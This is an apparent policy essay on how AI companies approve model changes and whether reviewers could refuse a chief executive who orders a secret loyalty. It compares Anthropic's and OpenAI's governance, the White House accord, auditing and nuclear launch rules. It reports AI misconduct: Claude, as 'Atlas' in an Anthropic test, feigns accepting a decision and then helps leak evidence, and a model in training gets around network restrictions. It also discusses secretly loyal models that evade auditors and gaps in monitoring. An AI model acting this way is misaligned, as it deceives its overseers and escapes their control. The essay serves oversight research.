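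But the passage is in the column of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic lists its own plans in a separate column. They include the logging system and ambitious security research but no commitment to restrict the chief executive. The company says it cannot commit unilaterally to the industry-wide recommendations because it might fall behind competitors that take fewer precautions.

That reason applies better to expensive measures than to this one. Hardening a data centre against a foreign intelligence service is expensive and could slow research. Requiring the chief executive to go through the same approval step as an engineer would probably cost much less, though preventing every administrator from bypassing it would take some work. Anthropic may already have such controls but not have published them.

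### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's main internal reviewer is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. Under the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends what safeguards a model needs. Leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors, oversees the decision. OpenAI explains in a post about the framework that the group can recommend approving a release, testing further or adding protection. Its members therefore advise their seniors or equals and cannot block a release themselves.

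The wording has become looser since then. In its November 2026 post, OpenAI says its determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the group. An employee could not use that sentence to insist that leadership consult the group before a particular release, though the company might only mean that minor decisions do not need the group's attention.

OpenAI's safety staff also share a manager with people who build models. When the company's head of safety left in July 2026, it placed the safety department under Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* reports that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, wanted safety engineers to have a say much earlier in the development of models and products. That is an advantage because a problem is easier to fix before training than just before a release. The disadvantage is that the safety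 staff's careers now depend on someone who is also responsible for research.

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed severe risks, and moved senior members to other teams. OpenAI denied this to ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026), saying that the people who lead its work on these risks all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Even by OpenAI's account, these people report to the chief executive through a chain of managers that includes Glaese.

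The Safety and Security Committee has more power. In September 2024 OpenAI said it would make the committee an independent board committee that could delay a launch, Peters reported for The Verge. Its chairman was Zico Kolter, a computer science professor. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that the committee would be able to halt a release even if it was permissible under the company's own risk thresholds. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company and appoints its directors.

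A release can go ahead unless the committee steps in, so the committee needs to hear about problems in time. According to Peters, company leaders brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases. If they leave something out, the committee may have no reason to step in. A Safety Advisory Group member whose advice leadership rejected would be the obvious person to tell the committee, but the published rules do not appear to give that member a right to do so.

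### Disputes over the joint safety board with Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor at the time, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve releases of powerful models. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described this to the New York Times in 2024. Microsoft first denied it, then confirmed it.

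Two other disputes concern what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told colleagues. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that Altman told OpenAI's directors the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. According to Hagey, Altman also said OpenAI's lawyers thought a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need the joint board's review, but the company's top lawyer did not know where Altman had got that idea.

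Much of this evidence comes from people who were in conflict with Altman around the time the directors briefly dismissed him in November 2023. A law firm that investigated for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety. Altman may also have been mistaken about the approvals.

Whatever the chief executive believed, a director who took his word would have thought that the safety board had approved all three features. Toner could check only by asking for documents. OpenAI could remove that uncertainty by having its release system check for a recorded approval and show the record to the Safety and Security Committee.

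### GPT-6.1 Astra and the pauses in training

In late September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' summary, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

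In its statement, OpenAI refers to the decision-makers only as "we", so readers can't tell whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the delay, whether leadership had wanted to release the model, or whether the board committee took part. The decision shows that OpenAI can refuse its own release at a commercial cost, but it is weak evidence that a reviewer could have refused if Altman had wanted to go ahead.

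OpenAI also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got around its network restrictions on 20 September, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A month earlier, Glaese had told reporters that teams would not be able to proceed until their training runs met new safety requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. So a manager responsible for both research and safety did stop research, though in that case she appears to have had the leadership's support.

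IT之家 also describes the Control Room, a system that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI built it into the infrastructure that runs the models, so the researchers in charge of each project do not have to provide their own off switch. The system could enforce a reviewer's refusal within seconds, but only if the reviewer is allowed to give the order, and IT之家 does not specify who is.

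Anthropic made a comparable decision, delaying the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic said it made the decision independently of any safety incidents. The article does not say who at Anthropic proposed the delay or whether anyone opposed it.

### The two companies compared

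| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who recommends? | Staff experts, who draft the Risk Report | The Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the trust must also approve if marginal risk is central to the case | Company leadership |
| Who appoints and can remove the people who decide? | The board, for the chief executive; the policy does not specify for the officer | The company's board, for the chief executive; the OpenAI Foundation appoints that board |
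| Who may overrule them? | The board, through its authority over the chief executive; the trust only by withholding a required approval, or indirectly through the directors it chooses | The Safety and Security Committee, which can delay or halt a release |
| Who learns of the decision? | The board, the trust and at least 200 employees; the public sees an edited report | The Safety and Security Committee, through briefings from company leaders |
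| Who approves one change to training data? | No published rule found | No published rule found |

OpenAI's committee has the broader power to stop a release, since it can do so whatever argument leadership used. Anthropic sends its written reasoning to more people, which makes it harder for the chief executive to misdescribe what reviewers found. Both companies rely on directors to restrain the chief executive, but directors are unlikely to see a particular training file.

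### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (by then part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form.

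The accord has four layers. Members of the government's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and set dates for them. CNA (2026) lists these dates, citing a White House statement.

| Layer | What the company does | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitors models during training and use for dangerous abilities, and for behaviour such as breaking into computer systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
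| Internal team | Checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Independently assesses whether the controls work | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receives the teams' and auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could presumably serve as its board committee. Anthropic might use a committee of directors that the trust helped to choose. Committees at other signatories may be less independent. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, for example, so even directors who do not work for the company need his support to keep their seats.

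The companies are to hire auditors by the end of December, but need not have minimum standards for their controls until the end of January. An auditor who starts before then would have to judge the controls against each company's own rules, or help write the rules and later assess whether the company follows them.

### Who chooses the auditor, and what happens after a bad report

Under the accord, the companies are to meet regularly to work out standards, and each hires its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the government does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. A developer could therefore replace an auditor who found too many problems with one who found fewer, as plants in Gujarat could before the trial there.

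Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and could gain business from stricter auditor qualifications. Her objection can still be checked against the accord, which asks only for "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accounting profession has detailed rules on all three subjects.

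She also warns that a firm that agrees to examine a few controls might truthfully give a favourable report while the main danger lies elsewhere, and that customers might read the report as approval of the whole system. Under the accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor checks whether controls are "operating as intended", so a company with a lax rule that everyone follows could pass. For training data, such a rule could let any colleague approve a change, including a teammate of the author.

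After a bad report, the board committee must ensure that the company fixes the problem. The accord's four commitments do not require the company to publish the report, tell the government or delay a release. Under Anthropic's own policy, outside reviewers can publish their criticism, and the trust must approve the choice of reviewers. If Anthropic applied the same rules to its auditor under the accord, it would exceed the accord's requirements.

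Some critics doubt that voluntary commitments can work. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, told AP that reducing the risks required strong legal liability and regulation, and a change in the race between companies. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), Trump announced the federal Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, on 4 October, and it is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. That would be around the beginning of February 2027, just after the accord's last deadline.

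### Embedded evaluators and the Illinois audits

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. An evaluator present during a model's training could see decisions that an auditor would later have to reconstruct from documents. They might learn, for example, that a data reviewer had objected to a file and that a manager had sent the file to someone else.

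Neither company appears to have published rules on who will choose these evaluators or what must happen if they object. Evaluators who depend on the company for access, pay and contract renewal would be in much the same position as Boeing's unit members. An outside body could choose and pay the evaluators, and they could have the right to report directly to the company's directors. They would also need a contract that the chief executive could not end because of an unwelcome finding.

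Illinois will require audits of AI developers from 2028. A company can abandon a pledge or rewrite its own policy when a competitor pulls ahead, but it cannot opt out of a legal duty. The duty alone does not make the auditor independent, and it did not in Gujarat. If Illinois developers pick their own auditors, state officials could recheck a random sample of the audits and bar auditors who missed serious faults. Officials would also need the power to act on a bad report, because otherwise a company could ignore it and go ahead with the release.

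## Orders from the top: nuclear launch and hidden loyalties in AI models

Anthropic's and OpenAI's published rules don't make clear whether an employee could refuse a change the chief executive had ordered. In the US nuclear forces, it is clear that nobody can veto a valid launch order from the president, even though launching a weapon takes many people.

### How the two-person rule works in a launch

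A president who decides to launch contacts a military command centre and proves his identity with a code from a card he carries. The centre then sends a coded order to the crews. For land-based missiles, two officers in an underground launch centre check the order against codes locked in a safe. If the codes match, they turn their keys at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both.

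Nuclear launch procedures prevent a lone officer from launching and let the crew recognise a false order. In 1977 the Air Force strengthened the safeguards against unauthorised launch after deciding to let crew members nap on duty, because a sleeping officer cannot watch the other one.

Nobody who receives a launch order from the president has the job of deciding whether it is wise. The president does not need the agreement of his military advisers or of Congress, and the advisers must pass on and carry out the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020). General Mark Milley, then the country's most senior officer, described his role as advisory in a 2021 memo to Congress, which the *Defense Primer* (2024) cites. The control system exists to let the president authorise the use of nuclear weapons and to prevent unauthorised or accidental use. An order from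 the president is authorised, so the system helps to carry it out.

A crew that refused would probably not stop a launch either. A squadron of Minuteman missiles has five launch centres with two officers each, and the missiles launch if any two centres turn their keys. Suppose each officer would refuse with probability 0.2, independently of the others. Both officers in a centre would then comply 64% of the time. The launch would fail only if at least four centres refused, which would happen about 6% of the time. If all ten officers had to agree, it would fail 89% of the time. The two-centre rule lets a squadron launch after an attack has destroyed three of its centres, but it also lets a launch go ahead when three crews refuse.

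### Major Hering's question

In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had rescued downed pilots in Vietnam, was training to be a missile launch officer. He had assumed that some check prevented one man from ordering a launch on a whim, and he asked his instructor how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn’t Sane?* notes that President Nixon was seriously depressed about the Watergate scandal at the time.

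The Air Force took Hering off the course and later discharged him for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership. It held that a launch officer did not need to know the answer. Decades later, Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) still found no good answer to the question.

The Air Force argued that nuclear deterrence depends on enemies believing that crews will act, and that an officer underground cannot assess the president's state of mind. This supports putting the check closer to the president, where someone can see him and ask questions, but it doesn't justify having no check at all.

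### Illegal orders and a second official

American service members must obey lawful orders and can face punishment for obeying a plainly illegal one. The law of war applies to nuclear weapons, so an order to destroy a city for no military purpose would be illegal. However, military law presumes that an order is lawful, and anyone who refuses one risks conviction if a court martial decides the order was lawful. A launch crew also sees codes but knows little about the targets or the reasons for the attack.

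Senior commanders know more. At a Senate hearing in November 2017, Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded the nuclear forces, said that he would have questioned an order he thought illegal and declined to proceed. When asked what would happen next, he said he did not know. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, told the same hearing that a president facing a reluctant commander could have the defence secretary give the order and, if necessary, replace either the commander or the secretary.

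Several proposals would require a second official to agree before the United States used nuclear weapons first. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, two Columbia University professors, suggested in 2018 that the defence secretary certify the order as valid and the attorney general certify it as legal. The president can dismiss both. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, preferred officials in the line of succession whom the president cannot dismiss, such as the vice-president and the Speaker of the House. A bill by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would instead require Congress to declare war first. Critics say these limits could slow a decision in an emergency and may conflict with the president's constitutional powers as commander-in-chief. Congress has adopted none of these proposals.

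### The same order at an AI company

Suppose an AI company's chief executive wants the next model to quietly favour him, whoever is using it, and tells an engineer to make the change. The company's approval system can confirm that the order is genuine, that two people signed the change, and that the version they signed is the one the company used. Like the checks a nuclear launch crew makes, these could all pass without anyone deciding whether to allow the change.

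Banerjee and Aarne define the integrity of an AI system as freedom from "secret or unauthorized" changes. The chief executive's order may authorise a change, but the change is still secret. A reviewer can therefore ask whether the company would be willing to tell customers about the change, whoever ordered it.

A second veto would also do far less harm at an AI company than in the nuclear forces, because a president may have only minutes to respond to incoming missiles, while nobody urgently needs to give a model a new loyalty. The law openly gives the president the power to order a launch, whereas no customer or regulator has agreed to let a chief executive alter a model in secret. A secret loyalty also loses much of its value once one informed person tells the public, whereas a launch order still works if everyone knows who gave it.

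### Why researchers single out executives

Banerjee and Aarne, who work with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, give three reasons why executives "warrant particular scrutiny". Senior leaders can often override security controls, they can explain unusual access as a business need, and they may influence the people who review their actions. A sudden jump in AI capability could also increase their temptation to make a powerful model serve them personally.

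In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group might use AI to seize power, the research organisation Forethought says it thinks leaders of AI projects are the most likely source of secret loyalties. Banerjee and Aarne think that, overall, foreign governments are the most likely to attack AI integrity, and they rate insiders of all kinds as moderately likely to do so.

Both assessments are judgements about the future. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as evidence of what concentrated power can do, but none of these involved an AI model. No public case shows an executive ordering that a model be given a secret loyalty. A 2026 position paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, names AI executives among the people a model might secretly serve, and mentions a released model that sometimes looked up one individual's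 views before answering. That model appears to be Grok 4, whose developer called the behaviour unintended.

The recommendations overlap, but they differ in how directly they would restrict a chief executive:

- Banerjee and Aarne want several people to authorise changes to training data, to the filters that screen it, and to the models that customers use. They also want logs that nobody can alter and an independent check that the released model is the approved one.
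- Forethought wants security that holds against "even the most senior insiders". Different teams would control different stages of development, several people would review all the code, and a separate team would test the defences by trying to insert a secret loyalty.
- Kwon and colleagues, whom Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* identifies as the position paper's authors, mainly want research on whether existing defences can detect secret loyalties. They also want AI companies to stop giving anyone automatic trust in the training process, including executives.

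Kwon and colleagues doubt that governance alone can deal with hidden loyalties. They argue that public scrutiny may deal with a loyalty that a company admits to, but that a secret one is designed to avoid scrutiny and therefore needs technical defences. That argument is strongest once the model is finished. While people are still making the change, some of them may know its purpose, and approval rules can affect how many of them do.

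### The case that approval is worthless here

A sceptic could argue that no approval rule restrains a chief executive, who can replace anyone who refuses, choose people who will agree, grant an exception, or describe the change as legitimate. If any of these works, the approval record will look normal. The sceptic is partly right about each of the four.

**Replacing people who refuse.** WorldCom's managers found other employees to make the entries their colleagues had refused to make. But anyone who is replaced for refusing an order can tell others about it. In October 1973, Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. Public outcry led the government to appoint a new prosecutor within two weeks. Richardson's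 refusal did not stop the dismissal, but it made it much more damaging to Nixon. A chief executive who needs secrecy has more to lose from such a witness than Nixon did, unless the employee is too frightened to speak.

A chief executive can choose the approvers if managers assign reviewers, or if only a handful of people understand the work and the executive knows them all. This is harder if a program assigns reviewers at random from several departments, or if one approver belongs to an outside body. The executive also has to guess correctly who will agree to the plan, because asking the wrong person reveals it.

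Granting exceptions is management override, and a written rule does little to prevent it. A technical lock can do more if the executive and the administrators who report to him cannot open it by themselves. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but gives several reasons to build them anyway. Customers can write some safeguards into contracts that the company cannot change alone. It is hard to justify removing a safeguard that barely slows anyone's work. Some leaders might abuse their power only if it were easy, so even a removable safeguard could deter them.

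The claim that the change is legitimate may be the hardest premise to answer, because chief executives do have the right to decide how their products behave. Banerjee and Aarne point out that organisations already blur the line between editorial standards and enforced loyalty. A company could make the line clearer by publishing every instruction that gives a named person or business special treatment. A reviewer could then reject any unpublished instruction of this kind without proving that the chief executive meant harm. This only works if the reviewer can recognise such an instruction in the material, and someone trying to hide one would disguise it.

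The sceptic's argument therefore holds for a rule that relies on the chief executive's own employees and that the chief executive can suspend without anyone outside finding out. It is much weaker against a rule that requires refusals, replacements and exceptions to be reported to an outsider.

### If five people have to cooperate

Suppose a chief executive cannot carry out an improper change unless five employees all cooperate, and each would refuse with probability 0.2, independently of the others. All five would cooperate with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Even though each employee is fairly obedient, there is a 67% chance that at least one would refuse and stop the change.

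The executive can do a lot to lower that figure.

| What the chief executive does | Chance that a refusal stops the change |
|---|---|
| Nothing; all five decide for themselves | 67% |
| Tells only two of the five what the change is for | 36% |
| Picks five people who would each refuse only 5% of the time | 23% |
| Replaces each person who refuses, once, with someone equally likely to refuse | 18% |
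| Tells only two people, picks both, and replaces each refuser once | 0.5% |

Telling fewer people works because employees cannot object to what they do not know about. A convincing false explanation has much the same effect. The numbers also assume that the five decide independently. If they all make the same choice, perhaps because they follow a respected colleague, the chance of a refusal in the first row falls from 67% to 20%.

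If the executive can keep replacing people without limit, refusals can't stop the change. But there is still a 67% chance that somebody refuses, and on average 1.25 people refuse before the executive has five who agree. If each person who refuses has a 50% chance of telling an outsider, there is about a 45% chance that the outsider hears about the change. If only two hand-picked people understand the change, the chance falls to about 5%.

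In this example, the executive gains more from secrecy than from the power to dismiss people. A company that wants its approval rule to work against orders from the top should therefore make sure that several people see what a change contains. In the tax example, the person who approved the training configuration saw only the data set's name and a number, and five approvals like that could still leave only one person who knew what the change contained.

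### What approval can still do

An approval rule can force the chief executive to involve more people, when one trusted engineer might otherwise be enough. If the rule requires reviewers from two other departments to read the file and its source, the executive has to mislead, persuade or bypass them. Each of these can go wrong, and the people involved may remember what happened years later, after they have left the company.

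The approval process can also leave a record. Banerjee and Aarne suggest storage that lets people add entries but not change or delete them. For an order from the top, the record should include who asked for the change, who refused, who replaced them and who granted any exception. The company also needs to keep a copy where the chief executive's administrators cannot reach it.

Delay is useful if someone can act during it. A company could make every exception wait ten working days before taking effect, or less for urgent safety fixes if an outside director agrees. An executive who wanted to add something to a model just before its release would then have to start earlier or postpone the release, and either might attract questions.

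Most importantly, the system should automatically notify someone the chief executive does not control whenever a reviewer refuses, a manager replaces a reviewer or someone skips a step. That person could be, for example, a member of the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic or of the board's safety committee at OpenAI. Because the notice is automatic, reviewers do not have to decide whether to risk their careers by contacting a director. Ordinary disagreements would also trigger notices, so the company could limit the system to its most sensitive changes and summarise the routine cases.

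None of this helps if the recipient ignores the notice or takes the chief executive's word for what happened. It also doesn't help if the executive can bypass the approval system, which is why Forethought pairs review with access controls.

### Legal protection for refusing or reporting

The law could make refusing safer for employees, but it usually protects them only if the order was illegal. California, for example, protects employees who refuse to take part in an activity that would break the law. Like Hering's successors, an employee who refuses has to be right about the law and may find out only afterwards whether they were.

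Even a lawyer might be unsure whether inserting a secret loyalty into an AI model is illegal, and Forethought warns that it may not be, technically. Banerjee and Aarne say the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies if a foreign government is involved. In other cases they expect prosecutors to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. As far as they know, no court has tested that law on an employee who altered a model through legitimate access. It would presumably be even harder to apply to an employee acting on the chief executive's instructions, because the company would appear to have given permission. Laws against deceiving customers or investors might apply if the company had promised that its model was impartial, but an engineer could not be certain that they would.

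Employees who report a danger have somewhat better protection. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, the federal government or a responsible person within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

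The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, which may exclude an engineer who reviews training data. The law also defines catastrophic risk in terms of mass casualties or more than a billion dollars of damage. A hidden loyalty that steered customers towards a partner's tax software would fall far short of that. One that helped somebody take over a government might qualify, but the employee would need reasonable grounds for believing it could.

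Forethought recommends broader whistleblower protection, with secure ways to report, as a last resort when other kinds of openness fail. Even a very good law would mostly compensate people after the fact. It could make employees more willing to refuse, raising the 0.2 in the example, but it would not stop the chief executive from finding someone else.

### Checks by outsiders

Outsiders do not have to fear the chief executive as employees do, but they usually arrive later and see less. Forethought wants independent auditors to examine models for hidden objectives, with access to the model's internals, the training data, the code and its change history. Auditors with less access may miss a great deal. Kwon and colleagues report that researchers have already given openly available models secret loyalties, and that auditors who could test only the models' answers did not detect them.

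Forethought also suggests taking a checksum of a model's weights as soon as training ends and keeping copies of the checksum in several safe places. An outside body with a copy could, without the chief executive's permission, check whether the weights had changed, as long as it also had access to the model in use. But the checksum cannot detect a loyalty already present when training ended.

As a large customer, a government could refuse to buy a model until auditors had examined it, and could write that condition into the contract. It could also buy from several companies and have their models check each other's work, since one executive is unlikely to control all of the companies. Forethought warns that these cross-checks would fail if one company pulled far ahead, because nobody else would have models good enough to check its work.

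Outsiders can therefore limit the damage from a secret loyalty even if they cannot refuse the original change. But they depend on companies for access, and a chief executive with something to hide would have a strong reason to restrict it. The executive could use commercial secrecy or national security as a respectable excuse.

### AI systems that refuse

AI systems already do much of the work at AI companies, so they could also refuse an improper order. Forethought recommends training them not to help anyone insert a secret loyalty or get around security. It suggests having them alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. An AI system might detect a suspicious pattern across thousands of files that no reviewer has time to read.

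The wording of the rule affects whether AI engineers would help insert a secret loyalty. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company trains its AI engineers to follow any legal instruction, because managers argue that wider ethical limits would reduce productivity. The AI engineers would then help insert a secret loyalty if no law prohibited it.

An experiment that Anthropic published in July 2026 shows that a model can resist a chief executive, and that such resistance is not simply good. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *'This is AI out of control'* (2026) describes the test. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the name Atlas and placed it in a fictional version of Anthropic's safety team, with access to staff messages and research files. They told it, among other things, to do "the right thing, even when it's hard".

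Atlas found conflicting results from a safety test of a model the company was about to release. It told its team and emailed a simulated Dario Amodei, who replied that he had reviewed the evidence and decided to go ahead. Atlas answered that it respected his right to decide. It then tried to contact outside researchers. When that failed, it gave the evidence to a junior employee called Jenny, encouraged her to take it outside the company and helped her leak it.

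Anthropic called this "clear misaligned behaviour". Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, said it was an example of AI out of control even if the motives were ethical, because a later model might act on worse ones. He also asked who would be accountable, since nobody had told Claude to leak anything or coach Jenny. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, objected that researchers can set up such scenarios to produce a particular result, and that Anthropic has an incentive to present AI models as dangerous. The instruction to do the right thing may have encouraged Claude, and a single scenario does not show how often it would behave this way.

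The test also combined two kinds of disobedience. A model that openly declines an order leaves people in charge, because they can do the work themselves or ask why. Atlas pretended to accept the decision and then worked against it. Companies could train models to decline openly without secretly working against decisions. If a model declined an order, the system would notify recipients the company had chosen in advance, such as a director and an outside auditor, so the model would not have to decide whom to trust with the evidence.

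Even open refusal has weaknesses. A chief executive could have the model retrained or use a version without safety training. Forethought suggests requiring several people's permission to use such versions, or not making them at all. The executive could also keep rephrasing the request. If a model refused 95% of the time and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be about 64%. Automatically notifying someone of each refusal would make this risky, because the first attempt would have a 95% chance of triggering a notice.

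False alarms could make the notices useless. Anthropic reported that about 30,000 AI agents were working on its research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. If each agent raised one false alarm a year, the recipients would get about 80 a day. They would soon need another AI system to help sort the alarms, and someone would have to decide who controlled that system.

### When AI replaces the employees who might refuse

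The five-person example assumes that the chief executive needs five people. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how quickly that is changing. It reports that by November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. People still made the major decisions about whether to train or release a model, but the authors expect companies to begin handing those decisions to AI systems too.

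Human review of AI activity has already become very selective. Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 records a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of those. That is roughly one in every million records, or fewer. Pistillo and colleagues mainly worry that AI agents with goals of their own could escape notice. But an executive's improper instruction to an agent could also go unread because people review so few records.

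Companies also have a commercial reason to remove the remaining approvers. If a change takes ten days to prepare and one day to approve, approval takes up 9% of the total time. If AI agents cut preparation to one day, approval takes up half. Anthropic has reported that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. A manager could remove approvers in good faith to shorten that wait, but doing so would still remove a safeguard.

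*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a fictional scenario from AI Futures Project, describes a chief executive who wants to give his company's models a secret loyalty. He lacks the technical skill and does not want to ask his engineers for something so close to treason, so he turns to an AI model that nobody monitors and that never refuses. The story shows how the engineers' possible refusal had protected the company by deterring him from asking them, though it is not evidence that such a plot will happen.

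If the chief executive replaced the five employees with five copies of one model, the protection would shrink even if the model were as principled as the people. The copies have the same training and would tend to make the same decision, so five would offer little more protection than one. Models from different companies would be less likely to make the same decision, but the chief executive could still choose which ones to use.

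Automation does help investigators in one way. A chief executive can speak to an engineer in person and leave no record, but an instruction to an AI system is usually text that the company can save. Forethought recommends logging how people inside the company use AI and reviewing the logs for attempts to tamper with models. The logs would need to include the chief executive's requests, and someone outside management would need access to them.

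Forethought also recommends that separate human teams keep control of different stages of development after AI can do all the work. These teams would slow the company down, and they would need enough time and technical help to understand what they were approving. A company could require their approval for only a few decisions, such as adding a new source of training data or replacing the model its own researchers use. For those decisions, the chief executive would still need approval from people who could refuse.
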